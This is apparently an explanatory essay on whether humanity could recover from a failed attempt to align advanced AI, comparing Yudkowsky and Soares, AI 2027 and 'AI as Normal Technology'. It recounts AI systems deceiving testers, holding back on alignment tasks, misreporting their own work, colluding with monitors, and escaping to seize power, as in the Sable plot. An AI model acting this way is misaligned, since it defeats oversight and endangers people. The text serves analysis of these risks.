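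People have also succeeded at difficult things on the first try, such as the Moon landing, by practicing in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the worry about AI is really that such practice won't be possible, perhaps because a misaligned system would work against the tests. That may be true, but it requires a separate argument.

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, questioned what "first try" means. On one reading, everyone will die if the first general AI system humanity builds is misaligned. Barnett thinks this is false because existing systems are already fairly general yet far too weak to disempower humanity, and he expects people to align many more systems before any could. He says that if "first try" means the last system before humans lose power, "last try" would be a better term.

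On Barnett's other reading, nobody could reverse the decision to deploy AI widely. He accepts that this may be true, but it is also true of electricity and the internet, so it doesn't show that AI is especially dangerous.

Barnett's first objection succeeds against the view that general AI will arrive all at once with the power to kill everyone. It doesn't rule out a critical try, because even after a hundred general systems, the next could be the first with a real chance of taking over. But it does require Yudkowsky to show why people would learn so little about that system from the hundred before it.

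The same difficulty came up in 2026, when a participant in the *Irretrievability* discussion asked whether stopping an asteroid would be a one-try problem. The participant asked whether deflecting a large asteroid would still count as a first try if people had already deflected a small one, and if so, why humanity's first try at surviving AI hadn't come in 2019, with the early language model GPT-2. One reply was that an asteroid sets a time limit. If the first mission fails and there is time to launch another, people can use what they learned. Launching a superintelligence is different because the attempt itself could prevent the next one.

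Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested treating "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit faces many new conditions, while the flight of a space capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts safely is new only in who is aboard. Kokotajlo thinks a dangerous AI would be closer to the rocket, partly because it could tell a test from the real thing. He compares this to spacecraft software that engineers can't read, with a setting they must switch on for every test and off for every real flight, which would make the tests much less reassuring.

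Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next and any generation could be misaligned. He also thinks people can make each try less dangerous. Realistic tests would make the real situation more familiar, while monitoring and backup safeguards would make a failure less likely to be permanent. Another participant hoped that tools for reading an AI's internal workings would also help, by catching a dangerous plan early. Someone replied that a company might catch one such system and still continue, for fear of its competitors.

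### Four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage

Carlsmith defines the first critical try as the point when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, humanity's survival depends on what those systems choose to do. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage, which leave people different amounts of room to correct a failure.

Suppose Agent A escapes from an AI company and copies itself onto servers in one country. Agent B later escapes from another company and does the same elsewhere. The table shows what happens if both try to gain power, with B escaping either three days or six months after A.

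| Kind of advantage | How the agents could take over | B escapes three days later | B escapes six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | A can do it alone | People can't stop A, whatever B does | People have already lost to A |
| Coordination | A and B can do it by working together | People must separate them or stop one of them first | The same, if A can hide until B escapes |
| Short-term correlation | They need no contact, but must act close together | People can't deal with both at once | People remove A and recover before B escapes |
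| Long-term correlation | They need no contact and can act far apart | People can't deal with both at once | People are still fighting A when B escapes, and lose |

If a single AI could take over on its own, people would have to prevent the takeover before it starts. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about such a takeover. Carlsmith thinks people might be able to keep any single AI from reaching that position by spreading power widely and improving their defenses as AI improves. This would be much harder if one system suddenly moved far ahead of the rest.

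A coordination advantage is harder to avoid. People may need a superhuman AI to defend their networks against a superhuman hacker, or to supervise an assistant whose work they can't follow. In the example, people might have assigned B to monitor A, and B could instead help A attack. People could reduce this danger by monitoring communication between AI systems and by relying more on simpler tools that they can check themselves. Carlsmith doubts that people could keep highly superintelligent systems from coordinating for long.

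Even if misaligned agents A and B couldn't communicate, they could escape within days of each other. A war could make both decide that their best chance had come. B might also see A's attempt on the news and act before people started looking for other misaligned systems. Carlsmith considers this kind of short-term correlation even harder to avoid than coordination.

A long-term correlation gives people more time, and the outcome depends on how they use it. If they need a year to remove A, B's escape after six months could overwhelm them. If they need only two months, they recover before B escapes, and this pair of agents no longer has a long-term advantage. They might also use what they learned from A to find the same fault in B. Better containment can therefore turn a critical try into a failure that people survive.

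### What depends on how well lessons transfer

Part of Yudkowsky's argument is a matter of logic. If a failure leaves nobody able to act, nobody can apply its lessons. People also can't observe how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to take over until it has one. They can stage such a chance, but then they have to know whether the AI believed it was real.

Logic doesn't establish that any AI will reach that position or that the critical try will probably fail. Whether an AI reaches that position depends partly on how much power people give to AI systems and how well people defend themselves. To show that the critical try will probably fail, Yudkowsky needs his fourth step, that dangerous systems will differ too much from the ones people have studied.

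This step can greatly affect the risk. Kokotajlo guessed that if alignment required only one critical try and had no difficulties beyond the usual overoptimism, people would have about a two-thirds chance of success. If two such independent tries both had to succeed, the chance of at least one failure would be 56 percent. If experience with weaker systems reduced the risk of each to 5 percent, that chance would be about 10 percent. Kokotajlo put the chance of failure under current plans at 80 or 90 percent, mainly because companies are racing each other and don't understand their systems well.

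If critical tries keep coming, people also have to learn quickly. Suppose the chance of failure is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. Each try is safer than the last, but the chance of surviving ten is only 9 percent, and it falls toward zero as the tries continue. If the risk instead falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving ten is 55 percent, and it stays above half however many tries follow.

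Developers could gather some evidence about which case is closer to the truth by settling on a safety method using one model, applying it unchanged to the next and recording how often it still works. One participant in the 2026 discussion said it would be important evidence if safety staff at the leading companies found they could learn a great deal from one model to the next. If methods usually kept working, that would support Christiano and Marks. It would be weakest as evidence against Yudkowsky's fear that an AI will behave well until it can win, because all the models tested would be ones that couldn't win.

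## Two takeover stories and the points where humans could have stopped them

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom named the "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its real goals once it is strong enough to win. Its goals don't have to change. It behaves well at first because people would otherwise retrain it or switch it off, and that reason disappears when they no longer can. This possibility is one of the main reasons to doubt that weaker systems would provide a warning.

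Bostrom describes how this might look from outside. AI systems cause fewer accidents as they get smarter. Driverless cars, for example, crash less often as their software improves. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and the record supports that conclusion until someone builds the first system that could take over.

A safety test provides much less information if a misaligned AI knows what the testers want, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new AI is misaligned, and an aligned AI always passes the test. If a misaligned AI would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 8 percent. If it would pass 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 29 percent. The abilities that would help an AI take over would also help it recognize tests, so passing would be the weakest evidence of safety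 for the most dangerous systems.

Weaker systems may still give warnings, as Christiano and Marks expect. Two stories from 2025 describe how people could waste such warnings, and one also describes how people could use them.

### Sable

The middle chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follow a fictional AI called Sable, built by a company called Galvanic. Sable has a long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on at once, as AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains. It also does most of its reasoning in long lists of numbers that people can only partly translate. The blogger Scott Alexander retold the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), and Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal-affairs site Lawfare,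 listed several of its assumptions. The story has six main steps:

1. Galvanic runs Sable overnight for sixteen hours on very hard mathematics problems. It has forbidden Sable to improve itself, and a smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts. Sable develops a way of thinking that the smaller AI doesn't recognize, and decides to improve itself and get free. People can't correct this because they don't know about it.
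2. Galvanic plans to release only a weaker version. Sable influences that version's training so that its own aims carry over. Galvanic does no real safety testing, so it releases the product without finding them.
3. Copies that work for customers make contact with each other. Some steal the full model and start it on computers that nobody monitors. This rogue deployment depends on poor security, and on speed, since Sable is out before anyone knows to look for it.
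4. The hidden Sable collects money, computers and human helpers, some of whom believe it is their boyfriend. It sabotages other AI companies and steers Galvanic toward building stronger versions of Sable. The helpers can do things that software can't, and the sabotage prevents a comparable rival from emerging. Intelligence agencies notice the hacking but blame human criminals.
5. Sable still needs people to keep its data centers running, so it doesn't try to kill everyone. It releases a disease that resembles a light cold and later causes cancer. People give it enormous computing power to find cures, and they let barely monitored AI replace the workers they have lost. Even if people became suspicious, they would find it hard to switch off the systems that were keeping them alive.
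6. Sable has so far avoided becoming much smarter because it couldn't be sure that a smarter version would share its goals. With the extra computers it solves that problem and becomes superintelligent. It no longer needs human workers, and everyone dies, either because it kills them directly or because its industry makes Earth uninhabitable.

Most of the chances to stop Sable come before step 5. Kraus points out that researchers could treat unreadable reasoning as a reason to stop, and that better security could keep the model inside the company. Laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and simpler AI models could continuously review Sable's memory and messages.

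Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a sufficiently paranoid company would see the warning signs and shut Sable down at once (*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, on the book's website). They gave Galvanic some real precautions so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies (*Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*), and they expect the most reckless companies to be much less careful. The book also suggests that if Galvanic stopped, another company with fewer safeguards would go ahead. If that is right, catching one dangerous AI only gains time unless somebody also restrains the other developers.

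The story was meant to be slow, though it may seem fast. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The plot could then have gone almost directly from the overnight run to superintelligence, skipping the steps at which people had a chance to intervene.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, and each generation helps build the next. By September 2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 are doing most of the research, making a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, but it doesn't need to escape, because OpenBrain has given it the job of aligning its successor.

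Several conditions make this hard to correct. Agent-4 reasons in a form that people can't read, and OpenBrain relies on an older, weaker AI to supervise it. The public doesn't have access to the strongest systems, so few outsiders can examine them. Human staff can't keep up with the research, but they continue to approve it because it is going so well. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is about two months behind, and officials fear that a pause would let it take the lead. This rivalry helps Agent-4 by making people hurry, whereas the AI in the Sable story benefits from the lack of a rival.

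People nevertheless get a warning. Agent-4 performs better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, which suggests that it has been deliberately holding back. Tools that partly read its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The evidence alarms the safety team but doesn't prove its case. An employee leaks the findings to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide what to do, and from there the story has two endings.

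| | The company presses on | The company slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and it keeps working | Researchers cut off secret communication between its copies, catch it lying and shut it down |
| Its successors | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals | Researchers go back to weaker systems whose reasoning they can read, and build up from those |
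| China's misaligned AI | It makes a deal with Agent-5 at humanity's expense | It makes a deal with an aligned American AI |
| Result | AI gains control of the economy and the military, then kills nearly everyone in 2030 | Humans keep control, though a small committee holds most of the power |

The same misaligned AI leads to permanent catastrophe in one ending and a correctable failure in the other. Recovery requires people to find evidence of the misalignment while Agent-4 still depends on OpenBrain's computers, and then to accept a delay in response. If Agent-4 had concealed itself a little better, the committee would have had no evidence to consider. *AI 2027* doesn't present the second ending as a plan to follow, and Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, calls it unrealistic.

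The authors have since revised their dates. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median estimates had been somewhat later. Kokotajlo said that month that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he expected such AI around 2030. Later dates give people more time to prepare, but people would still have little time to act after finding the evidence.

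### What good behavior can show

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue that no evidence could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike any in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly answers are weak evidence of the chatbots' goals. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a coworker's homemade cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone in the office, but it would be unreasonable to think so without specific evidence.

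S.K., who annotated the essay on the forum LessWrong, replied that no known AI could take over or live without people, so an AI would gain nothing by destroying them. If so, both theories predict the good behavior that people see today, and that behavior isn't evidence for one over the other. The cookie comparison also relies on people's long experience with coworkers who could have poisoned an office and didn't, whereas nobody has yet seen how an AI behaves when it could defeat humanity.

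Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems, including AI models that cheated on coding tasks and models that used blackmail in tests. They think this behavior shows that AI systems have alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues call it distinctly human. The difference may not matter much for whether humans could recover, because people also seek power and hide their intentions, so a human-like AI could be dangerous too.

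Researchers can also test the theory of the treacherous turn. If misaligned systems learn to hide their aims, some weaker ones should try to deceive people and do it badly. Some should also behave worse when they believe nobody is watching. If researchers became good at reading AI systems' reasoning and found neither pattern as the systems grew more capable, that would be evidence against the theory. A chatbot's good answers are much weaker evidence, because it may have learned which answers its makers want.

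### Whether the danger depends on a sudden leap

The argument that humanity gets only one critical try relies on a gap between AI that people can safely test and AI that could defeat them. Barnett and colleagues doubt that this gap is sharp. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world. If AI systems spend years in that middle range, people can observe problems and improve each new version. OpenAI made its models much more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any single breakthrough in alignment.

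The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar objection in a review quoted at length in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post about this dispute. (FOOM is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself.) He thinks the book jumps from today's models to strong superintelligence and skips the period that matters most. During that period, people could use huge amounts of AI labor for alignment research and would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like. Humans would align each new AI with help from the somewhat weaker ones before it, rather than having to align a superintelligence by themselves. MacAskill expects the move from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, much longer than the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky once considered possible.

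Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who enslave young dragons. They say it doesn't matter how slowly the dragons grow, because the adults will eventually act together and roast their masters. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them easier to tame. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris objected more specifically that if growth really is gradual, it matters whether people could have seen the dangerous behavior in weaker systems by looking harder. The dragons are a good comparison only if the young ones reveal too little about how the adults will behave.

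MacAskill's chain could also fail if the AI that helps with alignment is secretly misaligned, because that AI can pass its own goals to its successor, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Gradual growth would give humans more chances to notice, but it would also involve more generations of AI in which this could happen.

Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, that the book can't support its certainty of doom without a radical break between existing AI and superintelligence, and that it barely explains why AI would improve so suddenly. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but AI has spent years between the two. He told Collier that his argument doesn't depend on rapid progress.

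Max Harms defends Yudkowsky by pointing out that Sable, the AI in the book's story, can't improve itself very much until humans have already lost power. He notes that the book also mentions a version in which thousands of AI systems wait for the right day to act together. Harms adds that Yudkowsky thinks lessons from weaker AI have some use but aren't enough.

In a reply to Harms, Clara Collier withdrew the claim that the book needs a full intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever smarter AI. But Collier still thought Sable required a radical break, because it gains the desire and ability to escape in a single night. Another participant replied that only Sable's ability to act on that desire was new, since the book says AI models had thought about avoiding retraining as early as 2024. The participant also thought Sable's three technical advances were no stranger than the ones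 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Collier had already asked why people couldn't contain Sable using what they had learned from earlier systems, if Sable only does more of what those systems did. The participant pointed to the book's examples of safeguards that failed in new conditions. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. These failures make it likely that some safeguards will fail again, but they don't show that all of them will fail together. People survived the Portuguese failure and could work on fixing it.

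Alexander finds it suspiciously convenient that Sable improves when run on many machines, because this gives the story the sudden jump that more moderate researchers doubt. He prefers the gradual story in *AI 2027*, though he co-wrote it and so isn't a neutral judge. AI in Context, a team that retold the Sable story with fewer new inventions, thinks more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger.

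Collier would accept that building superintelligence carries an unacceptable risk of killing everyone, but objects to the claim that it certainly would. A sudden leap in AI capability would make the book's confidence easier to defend. Without one, a takeover is still possible, but its success depends more on how people respond.

### Why a lead of months could be enough

AI could improve in small steps and still leave people little time to respond. Harms makes this point about *AI 2027*, in which progress is continuous but becomes extremely fast. A steady change can also cause a sudden failure. One commenter on the dispute gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after cold weather stopped rubber seals in a booster from working properly.

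Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead matters more when progress is faster. If progress is ten times faster than today, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of progress at today's speed. In *AI 2027*, research on AI methods becomes about 50 times faster, so DeepCent's two-month lag equals more than eight years of research at today's speed. One project could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage even if no single step is large and its competitors are always close behind.

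The same arithmetic applies to warnings. If governments need six months to agree on rules after an AI accident, and progress is ten times faster than today, developers will by then have made five years' worth of progress at today's pace. The rules might fit the system that caused the accident but be useless for the systems then in operation. Slower progress helps mainly because it gives institutions time to respond before the problem changes.

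A company can lead in AI research without leading in military or industrial power. It may improve its software in days, but factories still take time to build and experiments take time to run. Collier reports that biologists were extremely skeptical that an AI could do the biological engineering in such stories without many rounds of slow laboratory work. Rivals can also shorten the lead by stealing a model or copying a published method. And a careful company could use its lead to pause. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can slow down partly because the government gives it computing power from other American companies.

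### What the rest of the world would be doing

Kraus considers three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where small mistakes can be disastrous. They also compare training to evolution, which gave humans tastes and desires that don't reliably serve reproduction. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. He also hopes that AI can help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus accepts that this may be true, but he can't rule out AI that is useful enough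 to help and safe enough to use.

Kraus notes that a superintelligent AI wouldn't necessarily have the power to take over. It might have to overcome billions of people and billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to be misaligned too, and to cooperate with each other instead of with humans. Kraus replies that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion. For instance, if some of the agents reported suspicious behavior, a plan with many participants would be hard to keep secret.

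The Sable story is least plausible on his third question. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its world has no meaningful AI regulation. Its plague lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. In the real world, the European Union already has a law on AI, and people found out that OpenAI's agents had carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Unlike Sable, those agents weren't trying to stay hidden for years, but investigators now know to suspect AI.

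Even if people become suspicious, they may not act. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", and that a disaster would help mainly if people had already begun to prepare. They add in *The Lemoine Effect* that early signs of danger tend to appear in weak systems that threaten nobody. Researchers get used to these signs, and no later one may seem different enough to alarm them. Kraus thinks it would take a whole book to assess their claim about shocks. In *AI 2027*, the committee sees the same evidence of danger in both endings, and in one of them it continues anyway because China is only two months behind.

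## "AI as Normal Technology" and the case that harm would stay correctable

In the two takeover stories, Sable steals the power it needs, and OpenBrain gives Agent-4 power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can prevent both. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change the world enormously but over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, and that people will stay in control and fix problems as they appear. They think this is the most likely outcome even as AI becomes far more advanced than it was in 2025, but they don't try to prove that catastrophe is impossible.

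### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. An AI that could run a power station better than any engineer has no power over the station until somebody connects it to the controls. Writers who fear a takeover usually assume that a capable enough AI will find a way to gain power. They doubt that anyone could prevent this, so they concentrate on giving the AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead let its capability grow and limit its power.

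"AI as Normal Technology" also compares AI with people who use AI tools, rather than with people working alone. Machines beat human players at chess partly because they calculate so fast, but few important jobs depend on that kind of speed. The paper predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for the takeover stories because Sable relies on human helpers. The paper argues that existing tests of persuasion can't settle the question, because they asked people to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity.

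"AI as Normal Technology" argues that organizations will be slow to hand over power to AI. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Progress is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, an AI that plays board games, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't safely put them in harder conditions until they were more reliable.

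This slow process should also expose misalignment while little is at stake. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws and steals them. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor think any AI that took instructions so literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

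Even a trusted AI wouldn't act unchecked. Having a person approve every decision would lose most of the AI's benefit, and the person might end up approving everything automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that engineers already use. A company can give an AI access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible and install cutoffs that stop it when it crosses a limit. Auditors can check it before and during use, and simpler, more reliable AI can monitor it.

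Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it was on course to do so. Nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model from which to calculate the odds for AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor would give little weight to estimates like Carlsmith's. But not knowing the odds doesn't make them low, and astronomers had good reason to keep watching YR4 until they could rule out an impact.

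### Resilience, and how a failure might play out

Some governments and researchers want to keep powerful AI in few hands, a policy called nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would leave society dependent on a single safeguard and unprepared if someone stole a restricted model. And if most products used the same few models, one fault could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

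They would rather invest in resilience. They sort their measures into four groups, and they concede that the last one could backfire.

| Purpose | Examples | If uncontrollable superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protect the free press and fair labor markets | Still useful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Fund research on risks, hire technical experts in government, require developers to disclose more | Still useful |
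| Prepare specific defenses | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders | Still useful |
| Spread AI and control over it more widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of defending against phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving up passwords. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. The paper therefore argues for putting most of the protection at the receiving end, and predicts that the same protection would work against misaligned AI.

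Suppose a company tells an AI agent to increase sales, and the agent starts stealing passwords to read customers' purchasing plans. It sends 10,000 phishing emails. Filters stop 95 percent, so 500 arrive. One recipient in ten clicks the link, and browsers block the fake page for 40 of those 50 people, so the agent gets ten passwords. If each password opens only one employee's files, the agent can read ten people's files. Someone then notices the strange logins, the customers change the passwords, and the company shuts the agent down. The agent does some harm, but the defenses limit it without depending on the agent having good intentions.

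The numbers are made up and apply only to an agent that doesn't adapt. If the agent practiced on a copy of the filter until half its emails got through, it would steal 100 passwords instead of ten. One of them might belong to an administrator who can create new accounts and erase the records of strange logins. Recovery would then depend on somebody noticing the early thefts in time.

### Faster AI and slower institutions

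By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more emphasis on how much AI might change society. With Rishi Bommasani, they announced a research organization called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three say they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that keeping control of AI required no drastic policies, while the new essay calls for "dramatic institutional change and broad societal resilience".

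Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. They place many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics in the same corner, because both groups expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. People in the opposite corner want to fit AI into existing institutions without changing them. STABL belongs in the missing quadrant, where people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

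The central claim hasn't changed. The 2025 essay already argued that slow adoption would delay AI's effects even if research on AI methods became arbitrarily fast. But the faster AI improves, the more the argument depends on institutions keeping up. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks, so by their own account much of the protection they rely on doesn't exist yet.

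### Whether adoption has been slow

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed testing their view by looking for rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, which might leave regulators unable to act in time. As of April 2025, they had seen no examples. They gave little weight to the finding that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent for personal computers within three years. They argued that computers were expensive and that asking a chatbot one question a week hardly counts as adoption.

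That reply is harder to make about power grids and water systems. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky report that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that safeguards are developing more slowly. Almost a quarter of the firms in a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI said they were using AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected companies to control AI mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

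AI companies have adopted their own products fastest, and AI agents now write most of the code at the leading ones. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents could finish without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of trained models. These companies face few of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere, because their staff know the technology well and they don't need a regulator's approval to let an agent change their research code. Yet AI research may be the most consequential use of AI, because a misaligned system doing it could affect the goals of its successors, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

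So far, AI does much worse at open-ended research than at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Kapoor's team gave an AI system the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors then graded the results. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*, the system ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature competently. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when its method failed, and judged its own work too leniently. It scored 2 out of 6 on one project and 1 out of 6 on the other.

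Two other tests had similar results. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at American national laboratories supplied ideas for follow-up studies and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine leading AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as one human researchers had recently developed. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that method's improvement.

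These results suggest that AI can't yet do research without people, but they are weaker evidence about how long that will last. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. AI could also speed up research without doing all of it. If it did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, a project that used to take a year would take about ten weeks, leaving people only that long to oversee it.

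### The argument with the authors of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, have debated Narayanan and Kapoor directly. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, says its main disagreement with them is about self-improvement. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that any list of things it can't do will become irrelevant.

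Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they don't rule out AI that improves itself. They doubt that this would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. Some knowledge can come only from trials on patients or experiments with economic policy, and societies won't let those speed up without limit. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments, or find a way to gain power without any, but neither side can yet test either possibility.

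Both sides support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, as Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, another Knight Institute essay. They disagree most over who should have powerful AI. Every additional developer is another possible source of disaster if a superintelligence could escape human control. But if AI is a normal technology, restricting it to a few organizations would concentrate power and weaken everyone else's defenses. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend spreading AI cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable if signs of danger appear early enough, but developers can't recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

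The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* objects to the historical comparison itself. AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Electricity, for example, never helped to design better electricity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says a middle position is hard to find because each side starts from a worldview that seems almost self-evident to the people who hold it. Narayanan and Kapoor's decision to measure progress toward self-improvement is therefore useful, because *AI 2027* also argues that self-improvement would change everything.

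### AI that works against correction

The paperclip robot is easy to correct because it doesn't hide anything. A robot that knew it was being tested could obey traffic laws and pay for its paperclips until it could gain more by stealing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models already show some deception, and they treat it as an important engineering problem. Developers can look inside an AI system and use other AI to help detect lies, and later safeguards may stop what they miss. So the argument requires people to get better at catching deception at least as fast as AI gets better at deceiving, but it doesn't require AI to cooperate with correction.

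Welleck reports that 114 of 135 papers written by current AI agents failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The reviewers caught the false reports because they had accurate records. An agent able to change the records would have been much harder to catch. Simple limits on access can keep an agent away from the records whatever its goals are. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI to do much of the monitoring, which brings back Carlsmith's concern that the monitor might cooperate with the system it is watching.

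Kapoor and Narayanan have also narrowed the role of slow adoption in their argument. They wrote their second essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but was far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They answered that their argument about jobs rests on slow adoption but their argument about misuse doesn't, because attackers don't have to wait for companies to reorganize. They were writing about human attackers, but an escaped AI wouldn't have to wait either. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need the company to adopt them first.

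Slow adoption therefore limits how much power people give AI, but an AI could still take more. If one tried, the outcome would depend on whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders generally have the advantage, because they can test their own systems and repair the faults before anyone else finds them. They admit that early internet worms upset this balance for a time and that AI might do so again, with schools, hospitals and power grids at particular risk.

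"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) also leaves out military AI, because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. This is a large omission when judging whether an AI takeover could succeed, because governments that fear losing a war may hand over power to AI much faster than a hospital would.

### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that humanity could be destroyed even if all of this works and people never lose control of an AI system. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would make available, whether people or machines use it.

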